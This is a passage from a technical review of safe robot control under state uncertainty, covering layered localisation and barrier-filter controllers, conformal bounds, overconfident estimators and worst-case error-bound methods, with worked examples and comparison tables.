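Vahs and colleagues write that their program, unlike predictive control, has no trouble with infeasibility, but this is true only while the belief is narrow enough. Suppose a robot starts on the centre line of the 4 m corridor with σ at 0.3 m and a 1 per cent risk budget split equally between the walls. It gets no readings, and its variance grows by 0.01 m² every second. The filter keeps it on the centre line, but after about 50 seconds σ reaches 0.77 m and no command satisfies the condition for both walls. To avoid this, the robot would have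 had to leave the centre line earlier to get a reading elsewhere, but the filter does not generate moves of its own.

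## Separate controllers for localising, moving and staying safe

A barrier filter keeps a robot within its risk budget but never directs it to localise. In 2026 Vahs and colleagues added a controller that does. Their robot runs three programs. The first steers it towards the goal as if its estimated position were exact. The second changes that command while the robot still needs to localise, and the third, a barrier filter, corrects the result if it is too risky. None of them searches a tree of possible futures while the robot is moving.

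### Why the three jobs need different speeds

They object to a single search because no one time step suits all three jobs. In their light-dark problem, the robot can move at up to 10 units a second, so a planner that decides once a second could send it from the goal to the edge of the forbidden region between two decisions. If the planner decides every 0.1 seconds, the robot moves at most one unit between decisions, but the trip to the light and back takes 20 decisions, more than Liang and colleagues' practical limit of about 15.

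The sensor in this problem gives five readings a second, so there is little to gain from making localising decisions more often than that. Safety checks need to run more often, because the robot can cross a safety boundary between two readings. Vahs and colleagues ran their 2023 Gaussian filter at up to 1,000 commands a second. Separate programs can each run at the rate their job needs.

### A radius for the uncertainty

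The localising program needs a measure of how uncertain the robot is. Entropy, the usual measure of spread, does not work for equally weighted particles, because its standard approximation is the logarithm of the number of particles. For 2,000 particles, that is about 7.6 whether they fill the room or are all in one spot. The standard deviation shrinks as the robot localises, but it gives an exact probability only if the belief is Gaussian.

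Vahs and colleagues instead draw a ball around the estimated position and use its radius. They set the radius by conformal prediction, which turns a set of samples into a bound that holds with a chosen probability, whatever the shape of the distribution. The program measures the distance of each of the N particles from the mean, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and takes the one in place

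```
r = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉
```

where δ is the accepted probability that the robot is outside the ball, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 8,000 particles and δ at 1 per cent, r is 7,921, so the ball reaches the 7,921st closest particle and leaves 79 outside.

If the particles are independent samples from the belief, the rule works because the robot's true position is one more sample from the same distribution. Its distance is therefore equally likely to take any of the 8,001 places in the sorted list, so the probability that it falls in the first 7,921 is just over 99 per cent.

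For a δ of 1 per cent the rule needs 99 particles, whereas the statistical bound in the 2023 particle filter needed about 15,000 to be useful at that level. The rule's guarantee is weaker, however, because the 99 per cent is an average over all the sets of particles the filter might have drawn. With 99 particles, the ball extends to the farthest one, and in about 37 per cent of draws the robot's true probability of being outside the ball exceeds 1 per cent. With 8,000 particles, that probability is nearly always between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent.

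A belief counts as localised when the radius is no larger than a target ε. If the ball of radius ε also lies inside the goal, the robot is in the goal with probability at least 1 − δ. In the light-dark problem, the radius starts at about 9.9 and must shrink to 1 or less, because the goal extends one unit either side of 0.

### A score that falls until the robot is localised

To get the radius down, Vahs and colleagues borrow the Lyapunov function from control theory. This is a score that is positive everywhere except at the target, where it is zero or less. If every command makes the score fall, the system ends up at the target. A barrier function stops a quantity from falling below zero, and a Lyapunov function drives one down to zero. Here the score W is a function of the belief and the target is the set of localised beliefs. The next reading is random, so only the average has to fall:

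```
E[W(next belief)] ≤ c · W(belief),   with c between 0 and 1
```

In an alternative version, the average has to drop by at least a fixed amount η at each reading, or by all of W if less than η remains. The expected number of readings before the robot is localised is then at most W/η, rounded up.

Nobody knows how to write down such a function for a cloud of thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues learn it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error on simulated runs. At every step before the robot is localised, it receives a penalty, or negative reward, of 1 plus the amount by which the radius exceeds the target. Reinforcement learning estimates a value function, the total discounted reward still to come. W is the value function with its sign reversed, so it is the total discounted penalty the robot will still receive before it is localised.

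That this cost falls on average follows almost directly from its definition. If each step costs exactly 1 and γ is the discount factor, the best command satisfies

```
W(belief) = 1 + γ · E[W(next belief)]
E[W(next belief)] = (W(belief) − 1) / γ
```

With γ = 0.99, a score of 10 falls to 9.09 on average, but a score of 100 would not fall, since 99/0.99 = 100. The theorem therefore covers only beliefs whose score is below 1/(1 − γ).

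At each reading, the program considers a few possible commands (seven in the light-dark problem) and discards those that do not make the score fall fast enough. It then picks the remaining command closest to the one the goal-seeking controller proposed. A robot that could localise at either of two walls therefore tends to use the one on its way to the goal. The required rate of fall is adjustable, and lowering it shortens the path but makes the robot less safe. Once the robot is localised, the program uses the goal-seeking command unchanged.

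The score does not depend on the goal, so Vahs and colleagues could reuse it. They trained a network to localise in one room, then used the same network for following a circle there, with new forbidden areas and starting beliefs not used in training. The network has to be retrained for a different room.

The theorem holds for the exact value function, which a trained network only approximates. Vahs and colleagues tested the approximation on a toy problem with two particles, where they could plot the whole function. Among 10,000 random beliefs, the score fell as required in 98 per cent of those not yet localised, and every simulated run ended with the robot localised. The full-size network may be less accurate. It passes each particle through the same small network and keeps only the largest value of each output across all particles. This makes the result independent of the particles' order,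 but also of how many particles are at each spot. The network therefore gives the same output for a belief with 1 per cent of its particles in the left-hand cluster as for one with 50 per cent there, if the particles occupy the same places.

The theorem about value functions assumes that a localised robot stays localised, but in practice its belief widens again when it leaves the light. If the belief widens past ε before the robot reaches the goal, the localising program takes over and may turn the robot back, and this cycle could repeat forever. The light-dark simulation hardly tests for this, because its motion noise widens the belief by only about 0.03 units in ten seconds.

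### Staying safe between readings

The barrier filter treats each particle as if it were the robot. It gives each one an ordinary barrier condition, in the reciprocal form for which So and colleagues proved the guarantee, then searches for one command that satisfies the conditions of nearly all the particles. With 8,000 particles and a risk of 1 per cent, the conformal rule requires 7,921 of them to stay safe and lets the filter ignore the 79 in most danger. The program has thousands of constraints but remains fast because it chooses only the next command.

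Which 79 particles the filter ignores determines what the guarantee covers. If the filter chose them by their current distance from the hazard, it could let 79 particles cross the line and return, then let a different 79 do the same. Over the interval, 2 per cent of the particles would have been unsafe, though never more than 1 per cent at once. So the program stores each particle's smallest distance from the hazard since the last reading and ranks the particles by that distance. A particle that has crossed the line keeps its place among the 79 even if it comes back.

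A particle's running minimum is positive only if the particle has been safe the whole time. If 7,921 particles have a positive minimum when the next reading arrives, the rank argument applies to entire paths, so the probability that the robot stayed out of the forbidden region throughout the interval is at least 99 per cent. The earlier belief barriers bounded the risk only at each moment separately. The running minimum resets at every reading, so the risks of successive intervals still accumulate over a task.

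### What the guarantee assumes

Like the bound in the 2023 particle filter, the proof assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief. This assumption fails immediately after an informative reading. In the earlier bump example, about 400 of 8,000 particles would be touching the wall before the bump, and the filter then has to copy each of them about 17 times. Vahs and colleagues point to other resampling methods that keep the particles independent.

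The rank argument would not hold exactly even if the particles were independent, because the filter chooses its command to suit the particles and cannot account for the true position. The robot may therefore be slightly less safe than a typical particle. The effect is probably small with thousands of particles and a command of two numbers.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use the same conformal rule in a way that avoids both problems. They simulate 500 complete runs in which they know the true state, record the largest estimation error in each, and use the 476th smallest as a bound. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, the error in a new run under the same conditions stays within that bound at every sampling time throughout the run, which lasts five seconds in their test. Since the bound affects the filter and the filter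 affects the runs, they repeat the calibration until the bound settles. The guarantee depends on calibration runs that resemble the real one, and on an offline calculation whose computational demands grow steeply with the number of state variables.

The theorem also requires the filter's program to have a solution at all times. There may be no solution if one cluster of particles is very close to a wall on its left and another to a wall on its right, because with motion noise the robot would then have to move in both directions at once. Engineers can let the program violate a constraint at a penalty, as on the underwater vehicle, but Jahanshahi and Chen point out that any violation removes the guarantee.

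Vahs and colleagues keep the 2023 assumption that a reading never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. They report never seeing this happen in their simulations or experiments, but nothing in the method prevents it.

### The tests against tree search

The main comparison uses two problems, with 100 runs of each. One is the light-dark problem with the forbidden region next to the light. In the other, a robot on a flat floor measures only its distance from a radio antenna, so one reading places it somewhere on a ring. In both problems the robot has to move away from the goal to localise.

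The rivals are two tree searches from Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*. CPOMCPOW simulates one sampled state at a time, and CPFT-DPW simulates a whole cloud of particles. Vahs and colleagues also ran their own system with parts removed. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal and never entered the forbidden region:

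| Controller | Light-dark: reached goal | Stayed safe | Succeeded | Antenna: reached goal | Stayed safe | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, 1 s steps | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| CPOMCPOW, 0.1 s steps | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| CPFT-DPW, 1 s steps | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| CPFT-DPW, 0.1 s steps | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Goal-seeking alone | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
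| Goal-seeking and barrier | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Goal-seeking and localising | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The tree searches behave as expected from the argument about time steps. When CPFT-DPW plans in steps of 0.1 seconds instead of one second, it reaches the goal less often (66 per cent of the time against 90) and stays safe more often (79 per cent against 35). Vahs and colleagues write that shorter steps have the opposite effect, which contradicts both their table and their explanation.

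Tests with parts removed show that the robot needs all three programs. Without the barrier, the localising program takes the robot across the line in 97 per cent of light-dark runs, because the best readings are right at the line and the training cost doesn't include the hazard. Without the localising program, the robot on the antenna problem stays safe but almost never reaches the goal. In the light-dark problem, adding the barrier to the goal-seeking controller alone makes no difference, because the estimated position starts in the middle of the goal and the controller has little reason to move towards the light.

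With all three controllers, the barrier at first stops the robot from moving right. The sensor is accurate near the light, so a robot there would get a reading close to 10. If the robot is elsewhere, its first readings rule out the particles nearest the light. As the right-hand end of the belief disappears, the barrier lets the robot approach the light.

### How much the comparison settles

The gap between 0.99 and 0.56 is much too large to be chance, but the tree searches were solving a different problem. They limit a plan's average cost, and Vahs and colleagues used the distance to the forbidden region as the cost and the negative distance to the goal as the reward. A robot with a 10 per cent chance of being 1 m inside the forbidden region and a 90 per cent chance of being 5 m clear of it therefore counts as 4.4 m clear on average.

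The reward in Jamgochian and colleagues' light-dark problem also gives the robot a strong reason to find out where it is, because it loses 100 points for stopping in the wrong place. The forbidden region there begins two units beyond the light, and the starting belief is much narrower. Both searches kept their average cost within the limit of 0.1, at 0.09 for CPOMCPOW and 0.04 for CPFT-DPW. Vahs and colleagues reused the search settings from that work on problems with different rewards, costs and speeds.

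The layered system also had the advantage of being trained in each environment beforehand, which these two searches do not require. ConstrainedZero also trains beforehand, and it limits the probability of failure directly. Vahs and colleagues did not test ConstrainedZero, Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner, or the method in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024), a later version of the cost-limited search. The software package *POMDPPlanners* (2026) includes ConstrainedZero, several other risk-averse planners and a light-dark problem with obstacles, so a closer comparison would be fairly easy to run.

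The most informative missing test would run a tree search on top of the same barrier filter. The argument about time steps is a good reason to give safety its own fast program, but a weaker reason to replace search with a learned score for localising. If the filter handled fast reactions, the search could use long steps, and the one-second CPFT-DPW already reached the goal in 90 per cent of runs.

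### The floating platform

In the hardware trial, the free-floating platform moved on three air bearings over a smooth floor, and its motion sensor detected the bumps. Each particle used four numbers to represent a position and a velocity, so a belief of 8,000 particles contained 32,000 numbers. The localising program ran at 10 Hz and the barrier filter at 50 Hz. Vahs and colleagues trained the score entirely in simulation and used it on the platform unchanged.

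In the trial with a narrow passage to a repair station, the robot's starting position was uncertain across a large part of the workspace. It bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds, which fixed its vertical position well enough for the passage, and was moving through at about 26 seconds. A second bump at 41 seconds fixed its horizontal position and let it confirm its arrival. In another scenario, two runs began with the same belief but different true positions. The robot needed one bump before it could go to the goal in the first run, and three in the second because the first two left its vertical position too uncertain.

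These runs show that the system works in real time on a belief that no Gaussian could represent. Vahs and colleagues describe individual runs and give no success rate, so we can't tell how reliable it is. The platform also got its velocity, with noise added, from an external motion-capture system, which a spacecraft with failed cameras would lack. A robot with only a motion sensor would have to add up its accelerations, and its velocity estimate would drift.

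### When localising and safety conflict

Each of the three programs has a guarantee, but no guarantee covers all three working together. The filter can change a localising command so much that the score no longer falls, and the robot then stays safe but makes no progress. This happened in a simulated room where the robot could localise only by bumping into walls. After a bump on the right, the belief split into clusters, one of which was already in the goal. The goal-seeking controller commanded the robot to move up and to the right, which would have taken the particles in the other clusters through a forbidden area. The filter blocked the move, and the robot stood still until time ran out.

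Such a stall shows up in the score, which stops falling. Vahs and colleagues added a monitor that, after one second without progress, replaces the goal-seeking command with the one that reduces the score fastest. This freed the robot in the simulated room.

It works when the pull towards the goal causes the conflict, but would not help if the hazard lay between the robot and the place where it could localise. Suppose the nearest good sensing spot is 5 m away across a pit, and another is 8 m away over solid floor. The score doesn't include the pit, so the move that reduces the score fastest may be the one the filter has just blocked. A single search that simulates both trips could choose the safe one.

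Another way to handle the conflict is to put both requirements into one program and decide in advance which gives way. Khass, Cosse and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields*, do this for a robot that knows its own position but is still building its map, which consists of thousands of small, fuzzy ellipsoids. The places most worth looking at are the poorly mapped ones, and those are also where the robot cannot be sure of its clearance. In outline, the program is

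```
minimise    ½‖u − u_ref‖² + w · s²
subject to  dh_safe/dt ≥ −α · h_safe
            dh_see/dt  ≥ −α · h_see − s,    s ≥ 0
```

Here h_safe is a barrier that limits collision risk, and h_see is a barrier that keeps the camera pointing roughly towards the most informative part of the scene. The slack s lets the program violate the camera condition with a penalty weighted by w. The safety condition has no slack, so it always takes priority. A further camera barrier, with its own slack, encourages the robot to turn towards better views. In simulation the slack rose as the robot entered narrow passages, and the robot stopped looking around until it was clear of them. If w is very large, however, the robot moves so aggressively towards unmapped areas that there may be no command that gets it out safely.

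The same group later replaced the fixed price with one that changes during the run. Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *Splat-CBF*, raise w when the robot has recently neglected looking, or when its path is about to enter unmapped space, and lower it otherwise. They also merge the camera barriers into one, which requires each view to provide a minimum amount of information about the map near the planned path. They compared the price rules on a single simulated route:

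| Price of not looking | Time to goal |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.05 | 308 s |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 75 s |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 130 s |
| Fixed at 2.0 | 342 s |
| Adaptive | 68 s |
| No slack allowed | never arrived |

If the weight on reducing uncertainty is low, the map stays uncertain and the safety barrier keeps slowing the robot down. If it is high, the robot takes detours to look at things. Without slack, the two conditions sometimes contradicted each other and the program had no solution. The adaptive rule is only slightly faster than the best fixed weight, and the difference may not hold beyond the one route tested, but engineers don't have to find that weight by trial. On a real car-like robot, the two conditions conflicted for 24 per cent of the run. The robot drove 28.2 m instead of the planned 24.8 m, and its safety margin never fell below about 5 cm.

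Controllers combined in one program can't run at different speeds. In tests with a simulated robot arm, Khass and colleagues solved the combined program in about a millisecond, but working out how each movement would change the information took between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds per update. Vahs and colleagues decided against merging their two conditions because the filter has to run faster than the localising program.

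Slack also has a drawback when a robot's position is uncertain. If the robot gives up localising whenever the two conditions conflict, its uncertainty keeps growing, and eventually no command may satisfy the safety condition either. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead makes localisation a hard constraint. Many estimators find the state that best fits the readings by minimising an error function, and the more sharply that function curves around its minimum, the better the readings determine the state. The barrier requires the curvature to stay above a set value in every direction, so the robot never enters a place where its estimator would lose track of it. This protects a robot that is already localised, but one that starts out lost is already outside the safe set. In a cramped space, hard limits on both localisation and collisions may leave it with no permitted command.

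## Bounded errors, and whether the stated uncertainty can be trusted

If its belief is wrong, a robot can stay within its risk budget by its own calculation and still crash often. Suppose a filter reports a standard deviation of 0.5 m at right angles to a wall, but the robot's real errors have a standard deviation of 1 m. With a budget of 1 per cent, the robot keeps its estimated position 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 m from the wall. That is only 1.16 real standard deviations, so the probability that the robot is past the wall is about 12 per cent.

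A stricter budget helps less than one would expect:

| Real σ divided by reported σ | Real risk, budget 1% | Real risk, budget 0.1% | Real risk, budget 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| 10 | 41% | 38% | 36% |

If the real errors are twice as large as reported, an engineer who wants a real risk of 1 per cent has to set the budget at about two in a million.

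An overconfident filter can also lead the planner to skip localisation that the robot needs. In the 4 m corridor, a robot with σ = 1 m has to localise before it enters. If its filter reports σ = 0.5 m instead, the planner calculates a risk of 0.006 per cent and sends the robot straight in.

### How a belief goes wrong

The best-studied cause of overconfidence is linearisation, in robots that build a map while locating themselves on it (simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM). Such a robot measures landmarks only relative to itself. If the robot and the whole map turned together by 10 degrees, every reading would stay the same, so the readings carry no information about absolute heading. Barrau and Bonnabel (2015) point out in *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* that the extended Kalman filter's covariance for heading shrinks anyway. The filter linearises each reading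 around its latest estimate. Because that estimate keeps changing, the rotation that leaves the readings unchanged differs slightly from one linear approximation to the next, so together the approximations seem to contain heading information that the readings don't.

*Affine EKF* (2024) credits Julier and Uhlmann with discovering that the covariance comes out too small even for a vehicle that stands still. Bailey and colleagues then found in simulation that more careful linearisation does not prevent the problem in the long run, but changing the variables does help. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) concludes that whether the filter is overconfident depends on how the designer defines the error to be linearised. A robot that has a correct map does not have this problem, though its filter can still be badly wrong when the belief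 is wide.

The main threat to particle filters, according to *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2026), is particle depletion, in which repeated resampling leaves only copies of a single hypothesis. This can happen even when no reading is misleading. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two identical rooms, with 1,000 particles split evenly between them. If the filter draws each new particle independently, the split drifts a little at every resampling, and after about 1,400 resamplings on average, one room has no particles left. At five readings a second, with resampling after each, that takes less than five minutes, and there is a 50% chance that the robot is in the room that lost its particles. With 100 particles, it takes about half a minute.

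A wrong model of the robot or its sensors also makes the stated uncertainty too small. Engineers check for this with the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), which is the squared error in units of the reported uncertainty. For a correct Gaussian belief, the average NEES equals the number of quantities estimated, which is 6 for a position and orientation in space. *Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots* (2026) reports simulations of a robot with four independently steered and driven wheels. The average NEES was 3.56 when the filter estimated the wheel parameters as the robot drove, and 10.39 when it kept them fixed, because the covariance did not include the parameter error. If that excess is spread evenly across the six quantities, the variances are 1.7 times too small, and a margin meant to limit risk to 1 per cent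 allows about 4 per cent.

The most abrupt failure occurs when the filter mistakes one landmark for another. Suppose a robot with σ = 1 m measures its distance to a door, accurate to 0.05 m, and the filter matches the reading to an identical door 2 m farther on. The reading is two standard deviations from what the filter expected, so a routine outlier check will usually accept it. The estimate jumps 2 m in the wrong direction and σ drops to 0.05 m, just as it would after a correct match, because a Kalman filter's covariance does not depend on the reading. The robot now appears to be localised, and every method described so far will let it pass close to obstacles.

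### How far off real filters are

Sansoni and Tosetti blame the field's benchmarks, which since 2012 have mostly scored the error of the estimated path and ignored the stated uncertainty. In *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026) ran four filters that combine laser scanner and motion sensor data on 67 recorded drives. Judged against the actual errors, the reported covariances were between 100 and 10 million times too small. A variance 100 times too small means a standard deviation ten times too small, which is the case in the last row of the table above.

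On the easier recordings, the filters reported millimetres of uncertainty, but their errors were centimetres. On the harder set, each filter lost track completely on at least 21 of 55 drives. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a filter reported centimetres of uncertainty while its error was kilometres.

Rønning and colleagues trace this problem to the correction step, which treats each laser scan as containing more new information than it does. Linearisation does not explain it, because the covariances were already far too small after a single reading. When the team varied the filters' settings on the same recordings, the reported covariance depended mostly on the settings and hardly on how well the scans fitted. A planner that uses such a covariance gets little warning when the robot enters a place where its sensor works badly.

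These filters track motion without a map of known landmarks, so their errors can grow without limit, and the figures may not apply to a robot that regularly gets position fixes. But the study shows that a commonly used filter can be wrong by far more than any margin allows for. Simulations in which the filter uses the simulator's own noise model cannot reveal this, because they make the belief correct by construction.

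Rønning and colleagues also give a test that needs no independent record of the true position. It runs two filters on the same drive and compares their disagreement with the uncertainty they report. In their example, two position estimates along a line differ by 2 cm at every step, while the reported variances are 1 and 4 square millimetres. The squared difference is 80 times the sum of the variances, against a typical value of about 0.5 for two well-calibrated filters, so at least one filter is overconfident. Agreement between the filters does not show that their reported uncertainties are accurate, because errors they share, such as those from a common map, cancel out.

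### Stated and observed collision risk

A wrong covariance matters only through its effect on the controller. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) studied this effect in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, using a simulated corridor, 6 m wide and 40 m long, where a wheeled robot has to get past people walking along or across it. The corridor has no landmarks, so the robot's position estimate drifts.

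The controller is a form of model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Twenty times a second, it draws 400 random variations on its current plan for the next two seconds, discards those with a collision probability above 5 per cent at any step, and averages the rest, giving more weight to those that score better. It then carries out the first command of the averaged plan. The collision probability accounts for the robot's uncertainty about both its own position and where each person will walk.

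Serfling and colleagues deliberately set each of these two uncertainties too small or too large and ran each combination at least 100 times. At every time step they compared the stated risk for the next moment with whether the robot was in fact within 0.8 m of a person, which they count as a collision. In the most crowded scene the averages were:

| Uncertainty about people | Uncertainty about own position | Stated risk | Observed collisions | Runs that reached the goal | Speed |
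|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% | 0.80 m/s |
| Too small | Too large | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47% | 0.80 m/s |
| Too large | Too small | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% | 0.72 m/s |
| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% | 0.80 m/s |

The stated risk is too low in every row, by a factor ranging from 2.6 to more than 100. Part of the gap probably comes from a mismatch in how collisions are defined, not from uncertainty. Serfling and colleagues describe the planner's collision region as a square that reaches 0.4 m to each side of the robot, but they count a collision at any distance under 0.8 m. A person standing 0.6 m away would count as a collision even if the planner knew every position exactly and correctly found nobody in the square. A circle of radius 0.8 m has about three times the area of the square, so this mismatch alone could account for the gap in the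 third row.

Comparing the rows gives stronger evidence, because the mismatch is the same in all four. The stated risk varies by a factor of 40, while the share of time spent in collision stays between 4 and 5.3 per cent, so in this scene the stated risk gave almost no information about the real danger.

The last row shows that exaggerating the uncertainty is not a reliable remedy. When both uncertainties were too large, the stated risk was half that in the third row, the robot sped up, and far fewer runs succeeded. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution: if a belief is wide enough, little of its probability falls on any small object. Suppose the robot's uncertainty about a person's relative position has a standard deviation of 2.5 m in every direction. The probability that the person is within 0.8 m of their expected position is then 1 − exp(−0.8²/(2 × 2.5²)), or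 just under 5 per cent, so a planner with a 5 per cent limit may drive straight at that position.

A flat wall does not cause dilution, because widening the belief always puts more of it behind the wall. The Gaussian belief barrier of Vahs and colleagues treats a round obstacle as a flat wall, which also protects it against dilution.

### Safe for every error within a bound

Methods that use no probabilities assume that the true state x is always within a known distance ε of the estimate x̂, and choose commands that are safe for every state within that distance. If the bound holds throughout the task, the robot stays safe throughout, and there is no risk budget to use up. The errors can have any distribution, and can be biased or correlated over time. A bound that is too wide may leave the robot unable to move, but it cannot make a dangerous command look safe, because enlarging the set of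 possible states can only rule out more commands. Engineers can test a bound before deployment by comparing the robot's estimates with an accurate external reference.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced the measurement-robust barrier function for robots that estimate their state from camera images. They evaluate the usual barrier condition at the estimate and subtract the most that an error of size ε could change it:

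```
∇h(x̂) · (f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε · (L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α h(x̂)
```

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change as the state changes. L₁ applies to the part of the motion that the command does not affect, L₂ to αh, and L₃ to the effect of the command. When the robot in the corridor controls its sideways speed, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ equals α, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(2 − ε − x̂), which is equivalent to moving the wall inwards by ε.

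For more complicated robots, the term L₃‖u‖ penalises strong commands because their effects are uncertain. Dean and colleagues work out the largest error for which the condition still has a solution. For a solution to exist, either the command must have a larger effect on h than the error could cancel, or the robot's drift without any command must be safe enough.

When the measured tilt of a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, was shifted by 0.2, an ordinary safety filter let the vehicle leave its safe range. The measurement-robust filter with ε = 0.2 kept it within that range. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later ran the method on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera (*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, 2021).

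Dean and colleagues assume that one measurement is enough to determine the state. A robot that locates itself by bumping into walls, or from its distance to an antenna, needs several measurements. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, therefore start from an observer, an estimator that combines measurements over time and whose error has a proven bound. In their first design, the bound M(t) shrinks as measurements come in, and the filter keeps h(x̂) above the largest amount by which an error of size M(t) could reduce h. In their second, the observer supplies a set of possible states, which can have any shape, and the filter looks for one command that is safe for all of them.

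Neither design handles motors that are too weak to carry out the safe command. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses this by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and requiring a margin for estimation error throughout.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, design the filter without knowing ε. They add a safety term to the barrier condition. The term grows with the command's influence on h and is scaled by two constants that the engineer chooses. If the error is below some size, the robot stays in the safe set. Above that size, it stays in a slightly larger set, so safety degrades gradually. An engineer needs ε only to work out which case applies. In a simulated corridor, with errors chosen to make the robot seem safer than it was, an ordinary filter failed at an error of 0.1. With the added term and both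 constants set to 2, the robot was safe but stayed close to the centre line and stopped following its route.

### Testing the possible states together

All these methods give up some performance by using worst-case figures that no single state may produce. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, reduce this loss. For each possible state x, the barrier condition has the form a(x)·u + b(x) ≥ 0, where a(x) is the effect of the command on h and b(x) collects everything else. One of their examples has a single state variable, with an estimate of 1 and a true value somewhere between 0.95 and 1.05. At the two ends the values are:

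| True state | a | b | Commands allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.185 | 0.459 | u up to about 2.5 |
| 1.05 | 0.215 | −0.103 | u from about 0.5 |

Any command between 0.5 and 2.4 is safe for every state in the range. A method that treats a and b separately combines the worst a with the worst b, though no state has both, and finds no safe command. The measurement-robust condition also has no solution here, because a is zero at the estimate.

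The robot has to check infinitely many states. Tan and colleagues first collect the pairs (a, b) for all of them and take the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. They prove that this doesn't change which commands are safe, because a command that is safe for two pairs is safe for every mixture of them. If the hull has flat sides, finding the worst pair for a given command is a linear program, a minimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its dual is a maximisation with the same answer. Showing directly that the minimum is at least zero would mean checking every pair, but a single candidate in the dual with a value of at least zero is enough to prove it. The filter therefore searches for the command and such a candidate together, in a single quadratic program of the usual kind.

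In simulation, a robot controlled through its acceleration started from 10 different points, with errors of up to δ in both its position and its velocity. With the ordinary filter, it left the safe set for every δ above zero. The measurement-robust condition had no solution for δ above 0.1. The filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues was safe for small errors but kept the robot unnecessarily far inside the safe set. The new filter was safe at every δ tested and restricted the robot least. On a simulated Segway, both the new filter and the 2025 one, with constants tuned for that error, kept the vehicle safe.

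For most robots the hull has a complicated shape, so the program has to enclose it in a simpler one. In the first test it used a 16-sided polygon, which certainly contains the hull. For the Segway, Tan and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid around 1,000 sampled states, but this does not strictly guarantee that the ellipsoid covers the states in between. They also leave open whether a robot that has a safe command now will still have one later. None of these tests used a real robot.

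### When no bound is available

Gaussian noise has no largest value. If a robot's error is Gaussian and independent at each of ten readings a second, it exceeds three standard deviations about every 37 seconds. For the error to have a 99 per cent chance of staying within a bound for an hour, the engineer has to set the bound at about 5.1 standard deviations. In the 4 m corridor, this leaves room only if σ is below 0.39 m, half the 0.78 m that a 1 per cent budget allows. The bound is stricter partly because it covers a whole hour, while the budget covers a single moment. The 5.1 figure is also somewhat too high, because real errors change more slowly than independent ones.

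Worst-case error bounds work especially badly when the robot is lost. For the robot that could be in either of two identical rooms 10 m apart, the bound is at least 5 m, which rules out nearly every move, as the single Gaussian did. In the light-dark problem with a forbidden region next to the light, a 1 per cent risk budget lets the robot move 0.2 units towards the light before its first reading, whereas a worst-case bound does not let it move towards the light at all.

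The bound can also be wrong, and it often comes from the kind of filter it was meant to replace. Agrawal and Panagou flew a small quadrotor towards a physical barrier, and it crashed into the barrier with the ordinary filter but not with theirs. For the bound, however, they assumed that the true state lay within the 99.8 per cent confidence region of an extended Kalman filter, so the bound is too small if the Kalman filter's covariance is too small. In the camera simulation of Dean and colleagues, the largest error in the run with the robust filter was 0.201, slightly above the assumed 0.2. The vehicle stayed safe, but the theorem no longer guaranteed that it would.

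An error bound is even harder to justify for a trained vision system. Dean and colleagues show that the error is small only where there are enough training images of similar states. If the system misidentifies a landmark, the error exceeds any bound based on normal operation.

### Margins measured on past runs

Conformal prediction produces a fixed bound, as the worst-case methods require, but derives it from measured errors and attaches a probability to it. Jahanshahi and Chen use conformal prediction to bound the estimation error over a complete run. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) apply it in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* to a related problem, in which the robot knows where it starts but plans with an inaccurate model of its own motion.

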